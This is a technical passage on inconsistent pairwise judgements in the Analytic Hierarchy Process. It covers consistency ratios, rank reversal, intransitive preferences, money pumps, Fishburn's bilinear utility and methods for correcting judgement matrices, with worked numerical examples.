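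Calvo and Mazurek's random design also produces many near-ties. When all wins have the same strength, the geometric mean ties any two items with the same number of wins minus losses. On average, about 1.5 of the 10 pairs among five items and 4 of the 36 pairs among nine tie in this way. The eigenvector usually separates such items by a small margin, and which item ranks higher can depend on the coding. Calvo and Mazurek count any change in the order of two items, including when a tie forms or breaks.

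Their one applied example is of this kind. NASA planners compared capabilities for a space station near the Moon and counted each win as 2. For the first six capabilities, the CR is 0.08 and the eigenvector ranks trash removal just ahead of a room table, by 0.163 to 0.161. If wins are counted as 6 instead, the table leads by 0.146 to 0.137. Both have as many wins as losses, so the geometric mean ties them whatever value a win is given. The changes in first place are more serious but much rarer.

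In a second experiment, the computer drew a separate strength between 1.2 and 9 for each win, which made exact ties in the geometric mean very unlikely. Calvo and Mazurek then squared every entry. The eigenvector ranking still changed in 37.9 per cent of the matrices with five items and 94.8 per cent of those with nine. First place changed in 24.5 per cent of the nine-item matrices. But these judgements were far too inconsistent to test the 10 per cent rule. None of the 5,000 matrices with seven items had a CR below 0.10. The ranking changed in 67 per cent of the quarter with the lowest CRs, between 0.13 and 0.46, and in 87 per cent of the quarter with the highest.

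So neither experiment covers a judge with a real order in mind, clearly different weights and a CR below 0.10. Such a judge probably runs a much smaller risk, because the eigenvector then stays close to the geometric mean. The result matters most to analysts who record only who won and choose the number for a win themselves. They can avoid the problem by using the geometric mean.

### How well does the ratio predict the error in the weights?

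A ranking can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, considers four items whose true weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The ratio of the first item to the second or third is 1.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers rounds to 1. The ratio to the fourth item is 2.33 for the first and 1.67 for the second and third, and both round to 2. The resulting matrix is perfectly consistent, with a CR of 0, but it ties the best item with the second and third.

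Garuti makes a similar point with three bars of equal length. A judge who calls the first bar twice as long as each of the others, and those two equal, is perfectly consistent and gets weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. On Garuti's measure of similarity, these weights match the true ones by only 71.5 per cent. A judge who makes only one of those two errors is less consistent, with a CR of 0.05, but gets weights that match the true ones by 85.7 per cent.

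This can happen because a judge's errors, like the judgements themselves, split into an explained part and a circulating part. The explained part looks exactly like a consistent set of ratios, so it changes the weights without affecting CR. The circulating part raises CR but does not affect the geometric mean weights. If the errors are independent and their logarithms are normally distributed with equal variance, the two parts are statistically independent. Among equally accurate judges, those with a low CR therefore have no better weights, on average, than the rest.

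CR is still useful for comparing judges who differ in accuracy, because careless judges tend to make larger errors of both kinds. In Crawford and Williams's simulations, the weights were much less accurate when the average CI was high. This account also fits two findings by Kazibudzki that Tu and colleagues cite. In his simulations, high inconsistency led to the choice of the wrong option, but he also found that less inconsistency does not always bring the weights closer to the truth.

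The same model gives a rough idea of the errors to expect. If the logarithm of each judgement has an error with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio between two geometric mean weights has an error with standard deviation

σ × √(2/n)

A CR of 0.10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. The typical error in a ratio of two weights is then a factor of about 1.5 with four items, 1.4 with seven and 1.3 with nine. So if one of seven items is truly 1.4 times as good as another, a judge whose errors typically produce a CR of 0.10 will put the two in the wrong order about one time in six. For a judge who typically produces a CR of 0.025, σ is half as large and the risk falls to about one in forty. If the items differ by only 10 per cent, the first judge reverses them nearly two times in five.

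The estimate of σ is uncertain, especially for short lists. With three items, there is only one redundant judgement, so the CR depends on a single combination of errors, which may be close to zero by luck. With nine items, there are 28 redundant judgements. A low CR is therefore better evidence of a careful judge when the list is long.

None of this applies to errors that follow a pattern. A judge who reports the square of every true ratio, calling an item 9 times as good when it is 3 times as good, is perfectly consistent for a list of any length. The order of the items is correct, but dividing a budget according to the weights would give the best item far too much. If the judge instead overrates one item by the same factor in every comparison, the CR is still 0, but the order can be wrong too.

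## Are inconsistent judgements mistakes or real preferences?

To call an inconsistent judgement an error is to assume that the judge has true weights in mind and misreports their ratios. That assumption is reasonable when people compare the brightness of chairs, because physics gives the true ratios. Someone comparing summer houses may have no such weights, and a cycle in their answers may accurately reflect their preferences. *Testing Transitivity* lists the rival explanations for apparent violations of transitivity: random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals, and truly intransitive behaviour.

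### What the scale forces on a careful judge

The Saaty scale makes some inconsistency unavoidable, even for a careful judge. Suppose A is truly 5 times as good as B, and B is 5 times as good as C. The right answer for A over C is 25, but the scale stops at 9. A judge who answers 5, 5 and 9 is as accurate as the scale allows, yet has a triad ratio of 25/9 = 2.78 and a CR of 0.101, which narrowly fails the 10 per cent rule. The gaps between whole numbers add smaller inconsistencies, which is why so few of the possible matrices are consistent. Temesi (2006), in *Consistency of the decision-maker in pair-wise comparisons*, describes this inconsistency as built into the method. Anyone who adjusts a matrix should first separate this inconsistency from the judge's own.

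The scale can't produce a circle of strict preferences, though, so a circle needs another explanation. A judge who knows the true weights and rounds each ratio to the nearest number on the scale may turn a weak preference into a tie but never reverses one. If A is 1.4 times as good as B and B is 1.4 times as good as C, rounding gives two ties and a 2 for A over C, which is intransitive but not circular.

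### Slips, fatigue and close calls

Mistakes should become more likely as lists grow and judges tire. Prusak and Stefanów (2011), in *Badania nad właściwościami operacyjnymi metody AHP*, tested this mostly on students in Kraków. Each participant judged the importance of five features of one product or service, six of another, seven of a third and eight of a fourth. Examples included a laptop and public transport. A supplementary test used three features of a grocery shop.

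| Features compared | Usable answers | Share with a CR above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 53% |
| 5 | 107 | 68% |
| 6 | 106 | 83% |
| 7 | 108 | 83% |
| 8 | 102 | 85% |

The main questionnaire required 74 comparisons over more than 20 pages, and Prusak and Stefanów suspect that tiredness made some answers random. Most can't have been random, because random matrices of five items almost never pass the 10 per cent rule, and nearly a third of the judges' matrices of that size did. The table exaggerates the effect of length, because judges whose CR is typically a little above 0.10 fail more often on longer lists even if their errors stay the same size. The most common CR was between 0.10 and 0.15 for lists of six, seven and eight features.

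*Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, by Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, gives averages, which avoid this difficulty. In 2010 they had 227 students in Budapest compare summer houses by how much they liked them, and countries on an imaginary map by size. Each student saw four, six or eight items of each kind. The table also gives a rough estimate of the typical error factor, calculated from the average CR with the correction for list length that Crawford and Williams's work suggests.

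| Items | Houses, average CR | Houses, typical error | Maps, average CR | Maps, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.091 | 1.8 | 0.007 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.103 | 1.9 | 0.008 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 0.126 | 2.0 | 0.014 | 1.25 |

Errors grow slowly as the list gets longer. The difference between houses and maps is much larger, although the different scales may account for part of it. Students could call one country 1.3 times as large as another, but they had to use the Saaty scale for the houses.

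Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the growth. Bozóki and colleagues calculated the CR after each answer. With six houses, it rose from 0 after five answers to about 0.10 after fifteen, in nearly a straight line. A judge of constant accuracy would produce such a line, because each answer after the fifth adds one redundant comparison. If later answers were worse, the line should bend upwards, but a statistical test across all the list lengths found no bend. The order of the questions made no difference to the final CR either.

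Only 38 of the 454 matrices contained a circular triad: 1 of the 137 with four items, 7 of the 157 with six and 30 of the 160 with eight. There were 88 circular triads among some 12,600, or 0.7 per cent, whereas random answers would make a quarter of all triads circular. Ten of the 38 matrices had a CR below 0.10, so the 10 per cent rule fails to detect some circular triads in real answers as well as in constructed ones.

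Four of the 38 came from the maps, and these must be mistakes, since areas can't form a cycle. The other 34 came from the houses, about 15 per cent of the house matrices compared with 2 per cent of the map matrices. Some of these may be real preferences. But the students also made larger errors about houses, and when two houses are almost equally attractive, a small error is enough to reverse the preference.

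### Several criteria, or several people

A judge who weighs several criteria at once can also produce a cycle without making a mistake. Nakanishi and Kinoshita (1996), in *On the Decision Maker's Stress in Applying Analytic Hierarchy Process*, give an example with three cars.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Status | B | C | A |
| Performance | C | A | B |

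Car A beats car B on cost and performance, B beats C on cost and status, and C beats A on status and performance. A buyer who always takes the car that is better on more criteria therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although each criterion alone gives a clear order. This cycle arises because the buyer counts the advantages in each pair and ignores their size. The AHP's weighted sum cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every car a single score.

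In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May looked for this pattern by asking 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, with the rankings rotated as in the table. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all in the direction that counting advantages predicts. This fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it, because each student answered only once, and a student with a consistent order could produce the same circle by mistakenly choosing the last item over the first.

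*Holistic versus Analytical Processing in Preference Transitivity* (Son, 2005) also supports May's explanation. People who thought about who would like each product had more transitive preferences than people who thought about three of its features.

Combining several people's judgements can create circular preferences, just as combining criteria can. *Multi-criteria decision making beyond consistency* (Carpitella, Kratochvíl and Pištěk, 2024) reports a case with real judgements, in which three experts compared five criteria for software that would help an Italian textile company choose suppliers. Their CRs were high, at 0.28, 0.20 and 0.47, but none of their matrices contains a circular triad. The combined matrix, which takes the geometric mean of the three judgements for each pair, does contain one. In it, quality is preferred to delivery reliability by a factor of 3.3, delivery reliability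 to environmental impact by 1.7, and environmental impact to quality by 1.3. No expert holds these circular preferences, so asking each of them to look for a slip would not necessarily remove the circle.

### Do people repeat their circles?

Asking the same question many times should separate slips from real preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky did this in 1969 with five gambles. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, which is easy to overlook on the wheels that displayed them, so people might choose between neighbours by the prize. The first and last gambles differ by 4/24, so people might choose between those two by the chance of winning. Someone who does both prefers each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, but prefers the last gamble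 to the first.

Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to such circles, and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other choices. They had to pick one gamble every time. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it over the other in more than half the trials. From the circles in these majority preferences, he concluded that people can be intransitive.

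Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that majority choices can form a cycle even when none of the preferences behind them is circular. They imagine a professor who meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays her order is A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The cycle arises in the same way as in the car example, with days in place of criteria.

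They therefore test a weaker claim, that the person has some transitive order at every moment but may change it between choices. If so, whenever the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The first two preferences must coincide with a probability of at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor's choices just meet this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, exceeds it with 1.1, even though the colleague's majority choices are transitive. With up to five options and a forced choice in each comparison, changing transitive orders can explain a person's choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy all these inequalities.

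Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data, to pooled data from earlier studies, and to a new experiment in which 18 unscreened students chose between gambles within three sets of five, again 20 times per pair.

| Data | Sets of answers | Outside the limits | Significantly outside, at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's selected volunteers | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Unscreened students | 54 | 18 | 2 |
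| Pooled data from earlier studies | 107 | 12 | 4 |

These numbers are close to what chance would produce if everyone's preferences were transitive at each moment. The one significant case among Tversky's eight participants is also less surprising because he had chosen them for their circular preferences.

However, both significant results in the new experiment came from the same student, each with a probability below 0.01. If students broke the limits only by chance, the probability that any of the 18 would do so twice at that level is roughly one in 200. This student is probably a real exception, but the test also assumes that answers are independent and that students are never indifferent, so the cause may not be a circular preference.

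Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. A person might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and rank them C, B, A the other half. They would then choose A over B half the time, B over C half the time, and C over A always. These proportions satisfy every inequality, even though the person's preferences are circular half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data, but prefer the simpler model.

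Their experiment gives clearer evidence about choices between closely matched options. They counted the circular triads in each student's answers, out of 200 triads over 20 rounds for each set of gambles. Choosing by coin toss would give an average of 50 circular triads. The students averaged 22 and 23 for the two sets of money gambles, which offered difficult trade-offs, but only 5 when the prizes were goods such as films or sandwiches. The highest count was 55, for money gambles with equal expected values, and even that student's answers did not differ significantly from what changing transitive orders would produce. When options are that hard to separate, a circular triad in one round is very weak evidence that the person's preferences are really circular.

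*Risky decision making* notes that several later attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern, including its own, failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his task and report many people whose majority choices formed predictable cycles. The two findings are partly compatible, because people who shift between transitive orders can also produce cyclic majorities. However, that account does not predict the direction of the cycle, whereas comparing options one dimension at a time does. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions how the mixture model treats variation and contrasts it with another approach to choice data. The evidence so far suggests that stable cycles exist but are much rarer than cycles from noise or changing preferences.

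An analyst can look for stable circles by repeating each question. Maas and colleagues calculate how reliable unanimous answers are. If a judge reports a true preference with probability 0.7 each time, five identical answers are 69 times as likely to match that preference as to contradict it. With a probability of 0.8, they are 1,024 times as likely. An ordinary AHP matrix contains each judgement only once, so it can't show whether a circle is stable.

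### Can someone exploit a person with cyclic preferences?

Even a stable cycle of preferences might be irrational. The best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose someone owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay €1 for the exchange. A trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging €1 each time. After three trades the person owns A again and is €3 poorer, and the trader can start over.

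One answer is that the person can anticipate these trades. If a refusal ends the offers, they can reason backwards from the last trade. Once they held B they would accept A, so exchanging C for B means ending up with A. They prefer C to A, so they refuse that trade. They therefore pay €1 once, for C, and stop with something they prefer to what they had. But the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that this defence fails against a persistent trader. If the trader makes three offers regardless of any refusals, the same backward reasoning leads the person to accept all of them.

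Another answer to the money pump argument is that pairwise preferences need not determine a choice from all three options. Someone who knows that A, B and C are all available can choose by some other rule and then decline to trade. A money pump can also take money from people whose preferences are never circular. A trader who met Regenwetter and colleagues' professor on the right days could charge her for each change of meeting place, and each time she would get what she wanted that day.

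The argument is a good reason not to act on every pairwise preference as it comes up. It doesn't help an analyst decide which of the three judgements to change, or whether any of them fails to match what the judge prefers.

### Separating the circle from the rest

An analyst can keep a circle that reflects real preferences. Nakanishi and Kinoshita would correct slips but treat a genuine circle as a separate system of values. They remove the judgements that form it, derive weights from the remaining comparisons, and then ask the judge the reason for the circle.

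In their example, a judge compares five items, A to E. The judgements all fit weights that halve at each step from A to E, except that the judge prefers E to C by a factor of 2. Since the judge also prefers C to D and D to E, these three preferences form a circle. Leaving out the three judgements among C, D and E gives weights of 0.516, 0.258, 0.129, 0.065 and 0.032 for A to E. Those three judgements alone give C, D and E equal weights.

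The example also shows how the rest of a matrix can help identify a mistake. Comparisons with A and B imply that C is four times as good as E, but the judge rated it half as good when comparing the two directly. One wrong answer, out by a factor of 8, would explain all of the inconsistency. A separate value system seems much less likely here, unless the judge gives the same answer when asked again.

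### A mixture that nothing beats

Skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn set out in 1982, represents cyclic preferences without removing or changing any of them. In ordinary utility theory, each option has a number u, and i is preferred to j when u(i) − u(j) is positive. Fishburn instead gives each pair a number φ(i, j), which is positive when i is preferred to j. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(j, i) = −φ(i, j). Since φ(i, j) need not be a difference between two utilities, φ(i, j), φ(j, k) and φ(k, i) can all be positive, so that i is preferred to j, j to k, and k to i.

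"Bilinear" describes how the theory compares mixtures, which are lotteries that pick one option with stated probabilities. For mixtures p and q,

φ(p, q) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j φ(i, j)

and p is preferred to q when this average is positive.

Even when preferences form a circle, so that every option loses to another, there is always a mixture of the options that no option or mixture beats. The proof uses a game in which two players secretly choose options i and j, and the second pays the first φ(i, j). By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value v: the first player has a mixture that wins at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a mixture that keeps the average loss to at most v. The players' positions are the same, so neither has an advantage and v must be 0. The first player's mixture therefore scores at least 0 on average against every option and mixture,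 so nothing is preferred to it.

For a symmetric cycle, let φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) all equal 1, and let the mixture choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The mixture scores c − b against A, a − c against B and b − a against C. None of these scores may be negative, so c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, and each probability must be one third.

If the strengths differ, each option's share is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Carpitella and colleagues illustrate this with a fund manager who prefers whichever asset is more likely to give the higher return. Asset D returns 9 per cent with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. Asset E returns 5 per cent with probability 2/3 and otherwise loses 1 per cent. Asset F always returns 3 per cent. D beats E with probability 5/9, E beats F with probability 2/3, and F beats D with probability 2/3. The manager's rule produces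 this cycle without any error. Subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning gives strengths of 1/9, 1/3 and 1/3, so the unbeaten mixture is 3/7 D, 3/7 E and 1/7 F.

Carpitella and colleagues conclude that a manager with €7 million should put 3 million each into D and E and 1 million into F. But the theorem is about drawing one asset at random with probabilities in those proportions, not about dividing the money. The divided fund earns more than 3 per cent only when D pays out, which happens one time in three. Putting everything into F therefore does better two times in three, so it beats the recommended portfolio by the manager's own rule.

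### From the mixture back to weights

Carpitella and colleagues apply the theory to a pairwise comparison matrix by setting φ(i, j) equal to the logarithm of a_ij. In the earlier circle, A beats B by a factor of 2, B beats C by a factor of 2 and C beats A by a factor of 4. The base-2 logarithms are 1, 1 and 2, so the mixture is a quarter A, half B and a quarter C. The geometric mean ranks C first, while the mixture gives the most weight to B, which beats C.

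A mixture is often not the answer a decision maker needs. A company that must appoint one of three candidates can use a mixture only by drawing lots, and the draw may select someone the judge likes less than another candidate. A mixture also doesn't rank the options. If one option beats all the others, the mixture consists of that option alone and doesn't show which option comes second.

Carpitella and colleagues therefore turn the mixture m back into weights. For each item i they calculate

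π_i = Σ_j m_j a_ji

which is how many times as good as item i the mixture is, on average. The weights are the reciprocals 1/π_i, scaled to add up to 1. In the example they are 0.29 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.33 for C. The resulting order, B, C, A, is one of those that contradict the fewest judgements.

For a whole decision, they find the criteria weights this way, then combine the matrices for the separate criteria into one by taking the weighted geometric mean of each entry. They derive the final weights from this combined matrix. The AHP derives a separate set of weights from each criterion's matrix and then adds them up. Combining the matrices first preserves circular judgements that separate sets of weights would hide. It can also produce different scores from the AHP's even when every judgement is consistent.

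In the textile company's case, both methods ranked the same software first and second but differed on third place. Carpitella and colleagues also compared their weights with the eigenvector on 50,000 random five-item matrices. The two always had a best item in common when the CR was at most 0.06, and more than 95 per cent of the time when it was up to 0.10. Near a CR of 1, the figure fell to about 58 per cent. These figures measure how often the methods agree, so we can't use them to decide which is better when they differ.

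The method has a serious weakness when the judgements are noisy. If one item beats every other, m contains only that item, and each remaining weight depends only on the comparison with the winner. The comparisons among the losers have no effect. In the brightness experiment, chair A beat the others by 5, 6 and 7, so the weights are in the proportions 1, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7.

| Chair | True share of brightness | Eigenvector | Weights from the mixture |
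|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The eigenvector is much closer for B because it also uses the judgements that B is brighter than C and D. An analyst who has good reason to believe a circle is real may accept this loss. When the inconsistency comes mostly from imprecise answers, the discarded comparisons would have helped to average out the errors.

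## Does correcting inconsistent judgements improve the result?

When a matrix fails the 10 per cent rule, the analyst can ask the judge to reconsider some answers or let a computer change them. Either approach can bring CR below 0.10, but this improves the result only if the new weights are closer to the truth, or to what the judge really prefers.

### Asking the judge again

Saaty's procedure starts from the error factors, which compare each judgement with the ratio of weights it estimates. The analyst finds the judgement with the largest factor and suggests a value that fits the other answers better. The judge can accept the value, move part of the way towards it or refuse. If the judge refuses, the analyst turns to the judgement with the next largest factor.

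Saaty illustrates this with a family that compares eight criteria for buying a house, with a CR of 0.17. The largest error factor is 5.3, for the judgement that the neighbourhood is six times as important as the condition of the house. Saaty uses Harker's method to find a better value. A judgement that fits perfectly satisfies a_ij × w_j = w_i, so a second w_i can replace its term in row i of the eigenvector equation. In the matrix, this means writing 0 for the judgement and its reciprocal, and 2 for the two diagonal entries in those rows. The eigenvector of the altered matrix then gives weights based only on the remaining judgements. By these weights, condition is 2.2 times as important as neighbourhood, so the suggested judgement is 1/2 instead of 6. If the family agrees, neighbourhood falls from second place among the criteria to fourth.

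Another of Harker's rules picks the judgement where a small change would alter λmax fastest. For the same family it picks a different judgement, age against finance. The rules disagree because this one measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to an entry. The entry for age over finance is only 1/8, so a fixed amount is a large proportional change. A given percentage change has the most effect on λmax when made to the comparison of neighbourhood with condition, about four times as much as for age with finance.

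### One doubtful answer, three rankings

Obata and Shiraishi give a five-item matrix with a CR of 0.167. Measured against the geometric mean weights, its largest error factor is 3.6, for the judgement that item 3 is five times as good as item 5. The next largest is 2.25. The other judgements give three indirect estimates of the same ratio: 0.6 through item 1, 1 through item 2 and 0.33 through item 4. Their geometric mean is 0.58, which makes item 5 1.7 times as good as item 3.

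The judge may have meant 1/5 and entered 5 by mistake. Or the judge may favour item 5 only slightly, as the indirect estimates suggest. It is also possible that the entered value of 5 is the judge's actual opinion.

| Item 3 over item 5 | CR | Weight of item 3 | Weight of item 4 | Weight of item 5 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as given | 0.17 | 0.384 | 0.209 | 0.278 | 3, 5, 4, 1, 2 |
| 1/2, the best fit on the scale | 0.02 | 0.237 | 0.205 | 0.432 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 |
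| 1/5, if the entry was reversed | 0.06 | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.496 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 |

Items 1 and 2 come last in every version, but which item comes first depends on this one judgement. With the geometric mean, a value of 3 or more puts item 3 first, and anything lower puts item 5 first. Items 3 and 4 are nearly tied in the last row, and using the eigenvector instead reverses their order.

We can't tell from the matrix which version is right. The best-fitting value, 1/2, gives the lowest CR, but a judge who reversed the entry meant 1/5. A judge who stands by the original entry of 5 may instead have overrated item 5 against the other items.

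A recent method also leads to the suggestion of 1/2. *Completions of pairwise comparison data that minimize the triad measure of inconsistency* (Furtado and Johnson, 2025) shows how to fill a gap in a matrix without making its worst triad any worse, and uses this to reduce inconsistency with few changes. In the five-item matrix, the worst triad, items 3, 4 and 5, is out by a factor of 15. If the analyst deletes the comparison of items 3 and 5, the worst remaining triad is out by a factor of only 2.14. The new value must then lie within a factor of 2.14 of all three indirect estimates, so between 0.47 and 0.71. The only number on the Saaty scale in that range is 1/2.

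### Changing as few judgements as possible

In *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2013) look for the smallest number of judgements that must change to bring CR under the limit. If only one or two must change, the judge was probably careful overall but made mistakes in those judgements.

Their program gives each judgement a switch. At 0 the judgement keeps its value, and at 1 it can take any value within set bounds. The program minimises the number of switches set to 1 while keeping λmax below its limit. The search is manageable because λmax is a convex function of the logarithms of the judgements, so for any setting of the switches, any local minimum is also a global one. Once the program has found a smallest set of judgements to change, it excludes that set and searches for others of the same size.

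In the five-item matrix, the judgement of item 3 against item 5 is the only one that can bring CR within the limit of 0.10 when changed alone. Changing a comparison outside the triad of items 3, 4 and 5 would leave that triad inconsistent by a factor of 15, which alone keeps λmax above 5.52, and the limit is 5.448. Within the triad, changing the comparison of items 3 and 4 can lower CR only to 0.13, and changing that of items 4 and 5 only to 0.107. If the limit were 0.11, changing the comparison of items 4 and 5 would also be enough.

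All nine scale values from 1/8 to 2 bring CR below 0.10 and rank item 5 first. An analyst who insists on the 10 per cent rule and changes only one judgement therefore makes item 5 the winner before consulting the judge.

Bozóki and colleagues tested their method by adding errors to Saaty's matrix of six cities' distances from Philadelphia (CR = 0.073).

| Planted error | CR | Single judgements that could repair it |
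|---|---|---|
| Cairo over Tokyo: 3 instead of 1/3 | 0.081 | None sought, since the matrix passes |
| Cairo over Chicago: 1/8 instead of 8 | 0.580 | 1, the right one |
| Cairo over Chicago: 2 instead of 8 | 0.108 | 6, including the right one |

Correction works best on the second error. The other judgements imply that Cairo is 7.3 times as far away as Chicago, close to the original 8. The error cuts Cairo's geometric mean weight from 0.260 to 0.144, and replacing the wrong judgement with 7.3 raises it back to 0.257.

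The first error goes unnoticed, although it does more harm to the ranking. It raises Cairo's weight from 0.26 to 0.38 and lowers Tokyo's from 0.40 to 0.28, so Cairo replaces Tokyo as the most distant city. In the third case, an analyst who picked one of the six judgements to change without asking would probably alter a sound answer and leave the error in place.

### Removing cycles first

Mikhailov and Siraj correct the directions of preferences before their strengths, and reverse as few preferences as possible. Suppose item i, with α wins in total, beats item j, with β wins. By Kendall and Babington Smith's formula, reversing this preference removes β − α + 1 circular triads. The algorithm reverses the preference with the largest β − α, then counts the wins again. If several preferences tie, it reverses the one that differs most, on average, from its indirect estimates.

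In their own five-item matrix, item 3 beats items 1 and 2 but loses to 4 and 5. Reversing either the judgement that 4 beats 3 or the judgement that 3 beats 1 would remove two of the four cycles. The algorithm reverses the first because it departs only slightly more from the indirect estimates, by an average factor of 3.1 compared with 2.9. It then reverses the judgement that 5 beats 3, so item 3 now beats every other item.

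If the tie had gone the other way, the algorithm would have reversed 3 over 1 and then 3 over 2, and item 3 would have lost to every other item. Both repairs take two reversals and leave the same triad ratios, because all four judgements about item 3 have a strength of 4/3. Dividing item 3's weight by 16/9 turns one repaired matrix into the other. The CR is 0.037 in both cases. (Mikhailov and Siraj report 0.055, which fits the matrix after only the first reversal.) Any inconsistency index based on triads gives the two repairs the same value, but they change item 3's rank in opposite directions. The geometric mean puts it third before any repair, second after the first repair and fourth after the second.

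### Smoothing towards the fitted weights

Other methods change many judgements a little. Xu and Wei (1999), in *A consistency improving method in the analytic hierarchy process*, give an algorithm that modifies a matrix until its CR is below 0.10, and prove that it converges. Zhang, Wei and Yu (2017), in *A New Method for Consistency Correction of Judgment Matrix in AHP*, describe it as a weighted geometric mean. The idea is to replace each judgement with a compromise between the judgement and the ratio of the fitted weights:

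b_ij = a_ij^t × (w_i/w_j)^(1−t)

where t is between 0 and 1. At t = 1 nothing changes, and at t = 0 the matrix is perfectly consistent.

Smoothing always lowers CR. With eigenvector weights, the error factors in each row add up to λmax, and smoothing turns each factor e into e^t. Since e^t is at most te + 1 − t, each row of smoothed factors adds up to at most tλmax + (1 − t)n. The largest eigenvalue of a positive matrix can't exceed its largest row sum, so λmax − n falls to at most t times its previous value.

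If the weights are geometric means, however, smoothing doesn't change them at all. Scale the weights so that their product is 1. The geometric mean of row i is then w_i. The geometric mean of the ratios w_i/w_1, w_i/w_2, …, w_i/w_n is also w_i, because the weights in the denominators multiply to 1. Row i of the smoothed matrix therefore has the geometric mean

w_i^t × w_i^(1−t) = w_i

With t = 3/4, for example, the doubtful 5 in Obata and Shiraishi's matrix becomes 3.6, and the CR falls from 0.167 to 0.089, so the matrix passes. But the weights and the ranking stay the same, and so does their accuracy. The judge has supplied no new information, so reporting the lower CR as evidence of better judgements would be misleading. Smoothing can shift eigenvector weights slightly, but it still uses only the original answers.

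Smoothing only part of the matrix can change the weights considerably. One of Zhang and colleagues' methods repeatedly smooths the comparisons of whichever item fits worst. They apply it to the eight-item matrix from Saaty's house example. By the time the matrix passes the 10 per cent rule, neighbourhood's weight has dropped from 0.188 to 0.123 and its rank from second to fourth. Saaty's procedure could have changed the ranking in the same way, but only with the family's agreement. Zhang and colleagues prefer corrections that stay close to the original numbers, but that closeness doesn't show whether the family would accept the corrections.

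### Warnings during data entry

A program can also check answers as the judge gives them. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) describes a program that accepts an answer if the earlier ones don't already imply a value for that comparison. Otherwise, it checks whether the implied value is within a set percentage of the new answer. If it isn't, the judge must revise either the new answer or the earlier ones.

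Suppose someone prefers item 1 to item 2 by a factor of 2, and item 1 to item 3 by a factor of 6. These judgements imply that they prefer item 2 to item 3 by a factor of 3. If they enter 5 instead and the tolerance is 20 per cent, the program flags the entry because the implied value is not between 4 and 6. They can lower the 5 to 3, or keep it and raise the 6 to 8, which makes the implied value 4.

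To set the tolerance, Ishizaka and Siraj simulated matrices with different amounts of permitted error, 5,000 for each setting. They chose the level of error at which about three quarters of the matrices had a CR below 0.10. This level falls from 63.2 per cent for three items to 57.3 per cent for five and 55.3 per cent for nine.

In Obata and Shiraishi's matrix, the doubtful judgement is item 3 over item 5. If the judge fills in the matrix row by row, the program gives its first warning at that judgement, the ninth of ten. But if the judge starts with the comparisons involving item 3, the program accepts the doubtful judgement and then warns about all three later judgements involving item 5. The judge can still change the earlier answer, but has to work out that it may be the cause.

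The tolerance also depends on the order in which the two items are compared. With five items, a judge can enter 7 where the earlier answers imply 3, because the difference is just under 57.3 per cent of 7. If the program asks about the same pair in reverse, it rejects 1/7 where the earlier answers imply 1/3. A limit on the ratio of the two values would give the same result in either order.

Early warnings have a clear advantage because the judge still remembers the reasons for the answer. Ishizaka and Siraj also want to prevent rankings from changing when an option is removed. In one of their examples with five options, the judge prefers b to a by a factor of 2 and the consistency ratio is 0.07, but the weights rank a above b (0.341 to 0.313). Removing option e puts b above a (0.421 to 0.344). They have tested the method only on simulated judges, so its effect on real ones is unknown.

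### A simulation in favour of correction

Finan and Hurley (1997), in *The analytic hierarchy process*, asked whether artificially lowering CR can help even when it is already below 0.10. They simulated a decision maker who is unsure of their preferences and can give only random, unbiased estimates of them. They then considered making the smallest change to the matrix that would reduce CR by a given amount, and concluded that this can make the analysis more reliable.

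This is compatible with the proof about smoothing, which covers only one kind of change. When a computer calculates a repair from the matrix and then derives weights, the two steps together are a method of deriving weights from the original judgements, so they can improve on a method that uses those judgements poorly. How much they can improve on it depends on the judge's errors.

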